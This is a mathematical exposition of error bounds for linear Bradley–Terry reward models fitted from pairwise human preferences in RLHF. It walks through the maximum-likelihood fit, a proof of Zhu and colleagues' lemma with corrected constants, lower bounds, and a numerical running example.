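# Error bounds for linear Bradley–Terry reward models in RLHF

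## What a linear reward model estimates from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between responses and fit a reward model to them, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for the responses people tend to choose. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after pretraining, but the reward model has the same role in it as before. The policy (the language model, seen as a rule for producing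 responses) learns from the human choices through the reward model, so the reward model's errors can become the policy's errors.

The theory of how large those errors are after n comparisons is fairly complete in one special case, where the reward is a linear function of fixed features and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the reward is then a logistic regression, which statisticians understand very well.

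### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. In RLHF the items are responses a and b to a prompt s, and the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward r, which gives

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

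The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The difference is the log odds that the higher-reward response is chosen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, interprets reward differences this way.

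As a model of annotators this is quite specific. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of assumptions that leads to it. Each response has a single true reward. An annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two rewards and picks the response with the larger sum. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators. (Replace the logistic distribution with a normal one and the result is Thurstone's model, an older relative.)

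Assuming standard logistic noise fixes the unit of reward. If annotators were twice as noisy, a true gap of 2 would produce the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1 does now, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases from any number of comparisons. So a fitted reward gap reflects both how much better a response is and how consistently annotators notice the difference.

### Why the reward needs features

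The oldest use of the Bradley–Terry model gives every item its own score. This works for public chatbot leaderboards, such as Sun and colleagues' example with 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Separate scores also can't be used for responses that nobody has judged yet, which are nearly all the responses produced during reinforcement learning.

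The way out dates from 1973, when the statistician Springall wrote the score as a linear combination of measured covariates. For language models,

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a) \rangle,$$

where the feature map φ turns a prompt and a response into a vector of d numbers, and θ is a vector of d weights to estimate. In practice φ is usually the last hidden layer of a language model, read at the final token or averaged over tokens. The dimension d is then large. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, list 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

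The theory holds φ fixed, but in most practice training also changes φ. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, whose set-up much of the later theory shares, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) acknowledge that InstructGPT's training could also change φ and call the fixed map a simplification. Their theorems for linear rewards therefore apply to a linear layer on top of a frozen network, and are at best a guide for a reward model in which every layer is trained. Frozen features are still used in some current work. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear scorers on 3,072-dimensional hidden states from a Llama model, although their target was numerical scores rather than human choices.

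### The fit is a logistic regression

Suppose comparison i shows an annotator the prompt $s_i$ with responses $a_i$ and $b_i$. Write $y_i = 1$ if the annotator picks $a_i$ and $y_i = 0$ otherwise, and define the difference vector

$$x_i = \phi(s_i, a_i) - \phi(s_i, b_i).$$

Because the reward is linear, the reward difference is just $\langle \theta, x_i \rangle$. If θ* is the true parameter, $a_i$ wins with probability $\sigma(\langle \theta^*, x_i \rangle)$. Treating the choices as independent, the log-likelihood of a candidate θ is

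$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(\langle \theta, x_i \rangle) + (1-y_i) \log \sigma(-\langle \theta, x_i \rangle) \Big].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) $\hat\theta$ is the θ that maximizes the log-likelihood, which has the same form as in logistic regression with predictors $x_i$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $\sum_i (y_i - \sigma(\langle \theta, x_i \rangle))\,x_i$, a sum of prediction errors, each multiplied by its difference vector. The log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

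If some θ gives the winner the higher reward in every observed pair, doubling θ always raises the likelihood, so no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists. This always happens when the difference vectors are linearly independent, which is common when there are fewer comparisons than features. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by searching only among parameters of length at most B, a bound chosen in advance.

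Unlike an ordinary logistic regression, this model must not include an intercept, a constant c added to $\langle \theta, x_i \rangle$. Swapping the two responses turns $x_i$ into $-x_i$ and must turn the probability p into 1 − p. The logistic function does this without an intercept because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), but σ(c + z) and σ(c − z) add up to 1 only if c = 0. With a nonzero intercept, two identical responses would no longer have even odds. An intercept could describe annotators who favour whichever response appears first on the screen, but that preference is not part of the reward. In practice, preference datasets often store each pair as "chosen" and "rejected". If the chosen response always comes first, every label is 1, and an intercept alone could fit the data perfectly without giving any information about θ.

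### A running example

A case small enough to check by hand will serve for illustration from here on. There is one prompt with three responses, whose features are

$$\phi(a_0) = (0,0), \qquad \phi(a_1) = (1,0), \qquad \phi(a_2) = (0,1),$$

and the true parameter is θ* = (1, 0.5). The true rewards are therefore 0, 1 and 0.5, and a1 is the best response. Annotators compare a1 with a0 900 times and a2 with a0 100 times, which makes n = 1,000. They never compare a1 with a2.

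The difference vector is (1, 0) in the first 900 comparisons and (0, 1) in the other 100. The response a1 beats a0 with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and a2 beats a0 with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622. On average a1 wins about 658 of its 900 comparisons and a2 wins about 62 of its 100.

Each comparison in this case involves only one coordinate of θ, so the MLE of each coordinate is the log of the ratio of wins to losses. With 658 and 62 wins, $\hat\theta$ = (log(658/242), log(62/38)) = (1.000, 0.490). The fit also gives a probability for a1 against a2, a pair that nobody compared. The estimated probability that a1 wins is σ(0.510) = 0.625, and the true probability is σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.622.

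### What comparisons cannot determine

The likelihood depends on $\theta$ only through the inner products $\langle \theta, x_i \rangle$. Two parameters that give the same inner products fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If we add a term that depends only on the prompt to any reward, both responses' rewards change by the same amount, so their difference and the choice probabilities stay the same. Lee and colleagues point out that the optimal policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's reward in this way so that human-written demonstrations scored 0 on average. But when annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is then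 no evidence that the first prompt got the better answer. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to the same prompt, and the prompt-only term no longer cancels once annotators compare across prompts.

The ambiguity is harmful when it involves a direction in which responses differ but the compared pairs don't. If we delete the 100 comparisons of a2 from the running example, every remaining difference vector is (1, 0), so the parameters (1, 0.5) and (1, 7) have identical likelihoods. But a1 is the best response under one and a2 is the best under the other, and no number of further comparisons of a1 with a0 would help us choose between them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes a realistic case in which the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, so comparing them leaves some directions unlearnable however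 many labels we collect.

The data determine all of θ if and only if the difference vectors span the whole d-dimensional feature space, which *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls the usual full-rank condition. With 4,096 features, this takes at least 4,096 comparisons, and no number is enough if one of the features is constant across the responses to each prompt. Failing the condition because of such a feature is harmless. Lee and colleagues show, for a squared-error fit to reward differences, that the parameter is determined only up to directions in which responses to the same prompt never differ, and that this is enough to recover every reward gap among the responses the sampling policy produces. The same reasoning applies to Bradley–Terry likelihoods if the compared pairs cover those differences.

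Many papers remove the leftover freedom in θ with a normalization, but the right one depends on the features. Zhu and colleagues require the entries of θ to sum to zero. This works when each response has its own indicator feature, because θ is then a list of scores and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The constraint removes that ambiguity, which is the only one if the comparisons link all the responses into one connected graph. For general features, the constraint can rule out the correct θ. It would do so in the running example, where both coordinates of θ are already determined and their true sum is 1.5, so the example does not use it.

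### The data covariance and the data norm

Full rank is a yes-or-no property, and an error bound needs something graded. The data covariance is the average of the difference vectors' outer products,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

Σ is computed without subtracting a mean, even though it is called a covariance matrix. Swapping the two responses in a pair doesn't change Σ, because $x_i$ and $-x_i$ have the same outer product. Σ also doesn't depend on the labels, so one can compute it before collecting any. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from the same policy, Σ is on average twice the covariance of the features among responses to the same prompt.

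For a parameter error $v = \hat\theta - \theta^*$, the data norm is

$$\|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \langle v, x_i \rangle^2}.$$

In the second form, $\langle v, x_i \rangle$ is the estimated reward difference in pair i minus the true one, so the data norm is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the pairs in the dataset, measured in log odds. Strictly, it is a semi-norm, since it is zero for any nonzero error orthogonal to every difference vector.

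In the running example,

$$\Sigma = 0.9 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

or diag(0.9, 0.1) for short, and the data norm of an error $(v_1, v_2)$ is $\sqrt{0.9 v_1^2 + 0.1 v_2^2}$. Misjudging the reward of a1 by 0.3 gives a data norm of 0.285. The same mistake about a2 gives 0.095, a third as much, because a2 appears in a ninth as many comparisons.

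### What "with probability at least 1−δ" promises

Bounds on the data norm hold with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. Zhu and colleagues prove theirs conditional on the queried pairs, so the difference vectors and Σ are fixed and only the annotators' choices are random. If fresh choices were collected repeatedly on the same 1,000 pairs of the running example, the wins of a1 would vary around 658 with a standard deviation of about 13, those of a2 would vary around 62 with a standard deviation of about 5, and each round would produce its own $\hat\theta$. A bound with δ = 0.05 holds in at least 95% of such rounds, but a developer with one dataset can't tell whether the bound holds for that dataset.

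The guarantee accounts only for randomness in people's choices. It assumes that the reward is linear in φ and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. It also treats the compared pairs as fixed, so it bounds the average error on those pairs. The error on a prompt outside the dataset depends on how that prompt's difference vectors relate to Σ.

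## The error bound for maximum-likelihood fitting

The standard result on how fast the error shrinks is Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \;\le\; C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

When λ is tiny, the right-hand side is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ divided by γ. Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons, and a model with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons for the same error.

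### Symbols and assumptions

As before, d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons and δ the allowed probability of failure. C is a universal constant, so the same value works for every dataset and feature map. Zhu and colleagues don't calculate it, but the proof below gives $C = 2\sqrt2$.

The curvature constant γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the assumptions allow. The slope at z is

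$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}},$$

which is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Where the slope is small, a change in reward barely changes people's choices, so the choices reveal little about the reward.

The norm on the left is the data norm with an extra term for the error's Euclidean length, $\|v\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v + \lambda \|v\|^2}$. The extra term keeps the matrix invertible when the data don't cover some directions. If Σ is invertible, we can set λ = 0, which leaves the data norm. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues suggest $\lambda = (d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2 n)$. This makes the two terms under the square root on the right equal, so the bound is $\sqrt2$ times what the first term alone would give.

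The lemma makes these assumptions:

- Every feature vector φ(s, a) has length at most L.
- The true parameter θ* has length at most B, the limit within which the fit searches.
- The true reward is exactly linear in φ, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- Given the queried pairs, the labels are independent of one another.

The independence assumption fails if several pairs come from one ranking of the same responses, or if an annotator's personal taste affects many labels in the same way. Queries chosen in response to earlier labels also need a different argument. The proof does not use the original paper's sum-to-zero constraint, so the version here omits it.

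### The proof

Let $f(\theta) = -\ell(\theta)/n$ be the average loss and $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$ the error. The idea is that $f$ curves upward at some minimum rate and label noise gives it only a small slope at $\theta^*$, so its minimizer $\hat\theta$ can't be far from $\theta^*$.

Start with the curvature. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2 f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\langle\theta, x_i\rangle)\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

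and the labels don't appear in it. Every slope in the sum is at least γ, so $v^\top \nabla^2 f(\theta)\, v \ge \gamma \|v\|_\Sigma^2$ for every vector v and every allowed θ. This is where the data norm comes from. The loss curves in proportion to how well the compared pairs cover a direction, so it's natural to measure the error in the same proportion.

The value of γ needs a correction. A difference of two feature vectors can have length 2L, so the reward difference can be as large as 2LB, and the correct constant is

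$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}}.$$

The lemma as printed has LB where this formula has 2LB. The correct value is 2LB, which the proof in the paper's appendix uses. The constant C can't absorb the discrepancy, because the ratio between the two values of γ grows exponentially with LB. When LB = 5, the printed formula gives γ = 0.0066 and the correct one gives 0.000045. The difference vectors are known before labeling, so γ can instead be the slope evaluated at $B \max_i \|x_i\|$, which often gives a tighter bound than either formula.

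Next comes the optimality of the fit. The estimate $\hat\theta$ minimizes f over a ball that also contains θ*. Moving from $\hat\theta$ towards θ* therefore can't reduce f to first order, which means $\langle \nabla f(\hat\theta), \Delta\rangle \le 0$. From the curvature we also know that the gradient changes by at least a certain amount between the two points, $\langle \nabla f(\hat\theta) - \nabla f(\theta^*), \Delta\rangle \ge \gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$. Together these give

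$$\gamma \|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\langle \nabla f(\theta^*), \Delta\rangle.$$

Zhu and colleagues derive the same inequality slightly differently, starting from $f(\hat\theta) \le f(\theta^*)$ and expanding f to second order around θ*. Their proof omits the factor of 1/2 in the quadratic term, and restoring it doubles the final bound. The lemma still holds because C is unspecified, but the omission would affect the numbers below. The gradient argument avoids this problem.

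What remains is the gradient at the true parameter,

$$\nabla f(\theta^*) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n V_i x_i, \qquad V_i = y_i - \sigma(\langle\theta^*, x_i\rangle).$$

Each $V_i$ is a label minus its probability, so it has mean zero, and the $V_i$ are independent. With infinitely many labels per pair the gradient would vanish at θ*. With finitely many it is a weighted sum of noise. Taking λ = 0 for now, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side of the previous inequality by $\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Dividing by $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ leaves

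$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The dimension d enters when we bound this gradient. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the difference vectors and V the vector of all n noise terms. Then $\|\nabla f(\theta^*)\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} = V^\top M V$ with $M = \frac{1}{n^2} X \Sigma^{-1} X^\top$. Since $\Sigma = X^\top X/n$, the matrix M is 1/n times the projection from $\mathbb{R}^n$ onto the d-dimensional subspace of vectors Xθ, which are the reward differences that some parameter θ could produce. So $V^\top M V$ is the squared length of the noise's projection onto this subspace, divided by n.

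A projection of independent noise should have a squared length close to its average, and an inequality from Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2012), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, makes this precise. A random vector V is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if $\mathbb{E}\, e^{\langle a, V\rangle} \le e^{s^2\|a\|^2/2}$ for every fixed vector a. Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian vector with standard deviation s in every direction. For such a V, any positive semidefinite M and any t > 0,

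$$\mathbb{P}\Big[V^\top M V > s^2\big(\mathrm{tr}(M) + 2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(M^2)\,t} + 2\|M\|\,t\big)\Big] \le e^{-t},$$

where ‖M‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The Gaussian case has a bound of the same form, so binary labels cost nothing extra here.

For our M, the trace is d/n, the trace of M² is d/n² and the largest eigenvalue is 1/n. Each $V_i$ takes two values that are exactly 1 apart, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard fact about bounded random variables, then gives s = 1/2. (Zhu and colleagues use s = 1, which would double the result.) Setting t = log(1/δ) and dividing by γ,

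$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)} + 2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1−δ. The middle term under the root is at most d + log(1/δ), so the right-hand side is at most $0.87\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2 n)}$, which is the lemma with λ = 0.

For λ > 0, the steps are the same with Σ + λI in place of Σ, except that the lower bound on the loss's curvature does not include the λ‖Δ‖² term of the squared norm. Two parameters of length at most B are at most 2B apart, so this term is at most 4λB². Writing u for $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$ and g for the gradient's norm under $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, we get $\gamma u^2 \le g u + 4\gamma\lambda B^2$. This implies $u^2 \le g^2/\gamma^2 + 8\lambda B^2$, which gives the lemma with $C = 2\sqrt2$. The trace of M becomes 1/n times a sum over the eigenvalues of Σ. This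 sum is at most d and can be far smaller when d is large.

The same proof works if people compare whole trajectories, such as complete conversations. In that case, $x_i$ is the difference between the two trajectories' summed features, and γ must allow for the larger differences in summed reward.

### The bound in the running example

The example has d = 2 and n = 1,000. Its data covariance, diag(0.9, 0.1), is invertible, so λ can be 0. The true parameter (1, 0.5) has length 1.118. Suppose the analyst sets B = 1.2. Every difference vector in the data has length 1, so reward differences on the compared pairs are at most 1.2, and γ = σ'(1.2) = 0.178.

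With δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is 2.996 and the numerator under the root is 2 + 4.90 + 5.99 = 12.89. The bound is

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.178}\sqrt{\frac{12.89}{1000}} \approx 0.32.$$

With probability at least 95%, the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the 1,000 compared pairs is at most 0.32 in log odds. If the error were 0.32 on a pair where a1 truly beats a0 73% of the time, the fitted probability would be 66% or 79%. That isn't very precise, but it is much better than knowing only B, since two parameters of length at most 1.2 can differ by up to 2.28 in this data norm. The bound drops below 2.28 at about 20 comparisons.

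The choice of γ matters even in this mild case. The general formula with 2LB = 2.4 gives γ = 0.076 and a bound of 0.74. The printed formula with LB = 1.2 gives the right answer here only because a0 has zero features, so no difference vector in the data is longer than a single feature vector.

These figures also assume that the optimizer found the exact minimum. Zhu and colleagues note that a fit whose loss is slightly above the minimum satisfies the same kind of bound with an extra term. If the average loss is η above the minimum, the argument from loss values gives an error of at most $2g/\gamma + \sqrt{2\eta/\gamma}$, where g is again the gradient norm. With η = 0.001, the second term is 0.11. A gap in the loss that most people would ignore can therefore add an error as large as the typical sampling error, which is calculated next.

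### Where the slack comes from

For large n, the covariance of a maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately the inverse of n times the Fisher information, which here is the second-derivative matrix of f at θ*. The slopes are σ'(1) = 0.197 for the pairs with a1 and σ'(0.5) = 0.235 for the pairs with a2, so the Fisher information is diag(0.9 × 0.197, 0.1 × 0.235). The expected squared error in the data norm is then

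$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{1}{0.197} + \frac{1}{0.235}\right) \approx 0.0093,$$

and its square root, 0.097, is the typical error. The shares 0.9 and 0.1 have cancelled. The estimate for a2 is much noisier than the one for a1, but the data norm gives it proportionally less weight, so each coordinate contributes about the same amount. For the same reason, the lemma's rate doesn't depend on how the comparisons are distributed.

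The bound of 0.32 is 3.3 times the typical error. Much of that gap exists because the bound has to cover 95% of possible datasets. Under the large-sample approximation, the 95th percentile of the error is about 0.17, or 1.7 times the typical error. The actual bound is therefore 1.9 times as large as a perfect 95% bound.

The tail inequality accounts for about 1.5 of that factor of 1.9. With two features and Gaussian noise, the exact 95th percentile of the squared length of the projected noise would be 5.99, but the inequality gives 12.89. This looseness matters only when the number of features, d, is small. With 1,000 features, the inequality would overstate the length by about 2%, and the 95th percentile itself would be only about 4% above the typical error.

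The other factor, about 1.3, comes from bounding noise and curvature separately. In a logistic model, the variance of a label is p(1 − p), which equals the slope σ' at the true reward difference, so pairs with little curvature also have little noise. The proof instead combines the largest possible noise variance, 0.25, with the smallest possible curvature, 0.178. This slack doesn't go away with more data or more features.

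Converting an error bound into a sample size squares any looseness in the bound. This bound requires about 10,200 comparisons to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, although 1,000 comparisons typically give an error of that size. I'd trust the bound more for how the error scales with n and d than for deciding how many labels to buy.

### A matching lower bound

The lemma generalizes a theorem by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They studied d items that each have their own score, which is the case where every feature vector is an indicator. Σ is then the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records how often each pair of items is compared. Their theorem covers Thurstone's model as well as Bradley–Terry, and its proof has the same structure as the one above.

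Zhu and colleagues extended the earlier theorem to arbitrary features and improved the bound's dependence on the confidence level. In the earlier theorem, the squared error exceeds a constant times t·d/n with probability at most $e^{-t}$, so log(1/δ) multiplies d, whereas in their lemma it is added to d. For δ = 0.05 and large d, this makes the squared bound about three times smaller, ignoring constants.

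Shah and colleagues also proved a minimax lower bound, which shows that no method can beat the d/n rate. For any estimator, some true score vector in the allowed set makes the expected squared error, in the data norm, at least a constant times d/n. Neither a different estimator nor a sharper proof could therefore remove the factor d from the lemma's bound.

Such bounds are derived from how hard it is to tell two parameters apart. A standard measure of how well data can distinguish θ from θ′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label distributions they produce. For the Bradley–Terry model, this divergence is at most $n\|\theta - \theta'\|_\Sigma^2/8$. With 1,000 comparisons, two parameters 0.09 apart in the data norm have a divergence of at most about 1. Any rule for deciding between them will then be wrong at least 14% of the time if both are equally likely. In d dimensions, the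 number of candidate parameters can grow exponentially with d, and picking the right one takes a divergence of order d. The candidates can therefore be about $\sqrt{d/n}$ apart and still be confusable, so any estimator must sometimes make an error of that order.

The theorem requires n to exceed a threshold that depends on the comparison graph and on B. With very few comparisons, the candidates would have to be too far apart to fit in the allowed set, and knowing B then limits the error more than the data do.

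The Fisher information gives a more concrete lower bound. Because the slope σ' is never above 1/4, the large-sample expected squared error is at least 4d/n. In the running example, the typical error is therefore at least 0.089, compared with the actual 0.097. Numerical scores wouldn't improve the rate either. Shah and colleagues found that the error scales identically in n and d for pairwise choices and noisy numerical ratings, with only the constants differing.

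The upper and lower bounds match in n and d, but not in the scale of the rewards. If reward differences can reach 5, γ is 0.0066 and the factor 1/(2γ) in the upper bound is 75. For large n, the actual factor would be only 1/√γ, or 12, even if every pair in the dataset had a reward difference of 5. The upper bound therefore overstates the error at least sixfold and the required sample size at least 37-fold. The lower bound understates the error, since it contains a factor that shrinks as B grows. Some dependence on scale is unavoidable, however. Shah and colleagues show that the minimax error goes to infinity if B can be arbitrarily large, because large rewards produce choice probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which makes the rewards hard to estimate.

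### A claim to a tighter bound

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claim to improve on the lemma. Let α be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ and suppose α > 0. For linear rewards, their bound in the notation used here is

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le \frac{\lambda+\alpha}{\gamma\,\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{d + 2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)} + 2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

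For a fixed λ > 0, this bound goes to zero as n grows, while the lemma's bound levels off at $C\sqrt{\lambda}B$, as they argue. But λ doesn't have to be fixed. When α > 0, Σ is invertible and the lemma holds with λ = 0. Both bounds then have the same form and differ only in constants.

The lemma's bound is at least as tight as the formula above, even when the error is measured in the norm with a fixed λ. The smallest eigenvalue gives $\|v\|^2 \le \|v\|_\Sigma^2/\alpha$, so the λ = 0 bound extends to any λ when multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/\alpha}$. That formula has the factor $1+\lambda/\alpha$ instead. In the running example with λ = 0.1, the two factors are 1.41 and 2.

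The explicit constants are convenient but not the best available. For the running example with λ = 0, the formula gives 0.68, about twice the 0.32 above, mostly because Chen and colleagues treat the noise as sub-Gaussian with parameter 1 instead of 1/2. Their proof leaves out the same factor of 1/2 in the Taylor expansion, but the gradient argument repairs the proof without changing the constants.

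I also think they are wrong to call any discussion of error bounds, including the lemma, meaningless when α = 0. Their reason is that the error can become arbitrarily large in a direction the data don't cover. But both papers restrict the parameters to length at most B, so the error is at most 2B in every direction. The λB² term in the lemma accounts for this, and the lemma remains true, though it is not very informative about directions the data don't cover.

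The paper does add a result for nonlinear rewards. The corresponding theorem by Zhu and colleagues has a term that stays positive however many comparisons there are. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that goes to zero, provided n is large enough and B is below a threshold that depends on how nonlinear the reward is. The bound also requires α > 0 for the covariance of the reward's gradients with respect to all its parameters, which takes at least as many comparisons as parameters. The paper's robot-simulation experiment used a reward network with 84 parameters. A language-model reward whose parameters are all trained has billions of them, so the condition fails for any realistic preference dataset.

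### Features computed from an imperfect model

So far the features have been exact. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study the case where the analyst computes them with a slightly wrong model. Their motivating example is an assistant that sees a user's messages but not the user's goals or beliefs. A learned model turns the conversation so far into a probability distribution over the hidden states, called a belief. The features are averages under that distribution, summed over the T steps of a trajectory. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the correct features, but the fit uses the approximate ones.

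Let ε bound the time-averaged distance between the computed beliefs and the correct ones, and let Σ now be the covariance of the approximate difference vectors. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a further factor that grows with the range of the rewards, their bound is

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \;+\; \frac{T L\,\varepsilon}{\gamma\sqrt{\lambda}} \;+\; B\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

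The term with n is the statistical error, the term with ε is the error from using the wrong features, and the last term is the error from regularization. λ can't go to zero, because the middle term would grow without bound. The theorem sets λ roughly proportional to ε, which makes the last two terms of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. More preference data doesn't directly reduce either of them. Once n reaches the order of 1/ε, the statistical term is no larger than the other two, and a more accurate model then helps more than additional data. Halving the last two terms requires reducing ε by a factor of four.

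This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the error levels off, but a small change to the running example shows that it can. Suppose the analyst's model gives the features of a1 as (0.9, 0) when they are really (1, 0). People still choose a1 over a0 with log odds of 1, so the fitted weight on that coordinate converges to 1/0.9 = 1.11 instead of 1. The resulting error in the data norm is 0.095, nearly as large as the typical sampling error at 1,000 comparisons, and it is still 0.095 after a million. This consistent error is harmless if the same distorted features are used to compute the reward, since (1/0.9) × 0.9 = 1. If the distortion varies between conversations, the errors no longer cancel, and the rewards are wrong too.

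## What feature coverage determines

The bound on the data norm limits the average error over the pairs that annotators compared. A developer usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether the reward model ranks two particular responses correctly. If x is the difference vector of those two responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\langle \hat\theta-\theta^*, x\rangle| \;\le\; \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\|x\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}, \qquad \|x\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x}.$$

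The left side is the error in one reward difference, and the lemma bounds the first factor on the right. The second factor, the inverse-covariance length of x, depends on the features but not the labels. It is large when x points in a direction along which the compared responses rarely differed.

Suppose λ = 0 and Σ is invertible. The squared lengths of the dataset's own difference vectors then average exactly d, because their average is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, so a length near √d is ordinary. If annotators compared a pair m times, the squared length of its difference vector is at most n/m. So n divided by the squared length can be read as the number of direct comparisons that would be as informative about that pair as the whole dataset.

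### A pair that nobody compared

For a1 against a2 in the running example, the difference vector is x = (1, −1) and Σ⁻¹ is diag(1.11, 10), so the length of x in the Σ⁻¹ norm is √11.11 = 3.33. Multiplying this by the data-norm bound of 0.32 gives an error bound of 1.06. The true difference is only 0.5, so an error within the bound could reverse the ranking of the two responses.

The actual error is much smaller. The fit estimates the two coordinates from separate comparisons, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

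$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{900\times 0.197}+\frac{1}{100\times 0.235}} \approx 0.22.$$

That is about what 90 (1,000/11.11) direct comparisons of a1 with a2 would give. The fit would rank a1 above a2 in about 99% of datasets.

The bound is 4.8 times the standard error. A factor of 3.3 comes from the data-norm bound, and Cauchy–Schwarz contributes a further factor of 1.5. The inequality is tight only when the parameter error is parallel to Σ⁻¹x. Random errors spread over d directions, so for one fixed pair the inequality typically overstates that pair's error by a factor of about √d, which is 64 with 4,096 features. However, the bound holds for every pair at once, including pairs chosen after seeing the fit. This is necessary for reinforcement learning, which searches for responses with high estimated rewards.

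### The confidence ellipsoid

The parameters within a data-norm distance r of $\hat\theta$ form an ellipsoid. Its half-axis along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue μ is r/√μ, so it is longest in the directions with the least data. In the example, with r = 0.32, the half-axes are 0.34 for the weight that determines a1's reward and 1.01 for the weight that determines a2's. Within the ellipsoid, a pair's reward difference varies from its estimate by up to r times the pair's length.

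The parameter (0.71, 0.96) satisfies the limit B = 1.2 and lies inside the ellipse around the estimate (1.00, 0.49), at a data-norm distance of 0.31. Yet under this parameter, a2 is the best response. The ellipse includes it because the data norm gives little weight to errors about a2.

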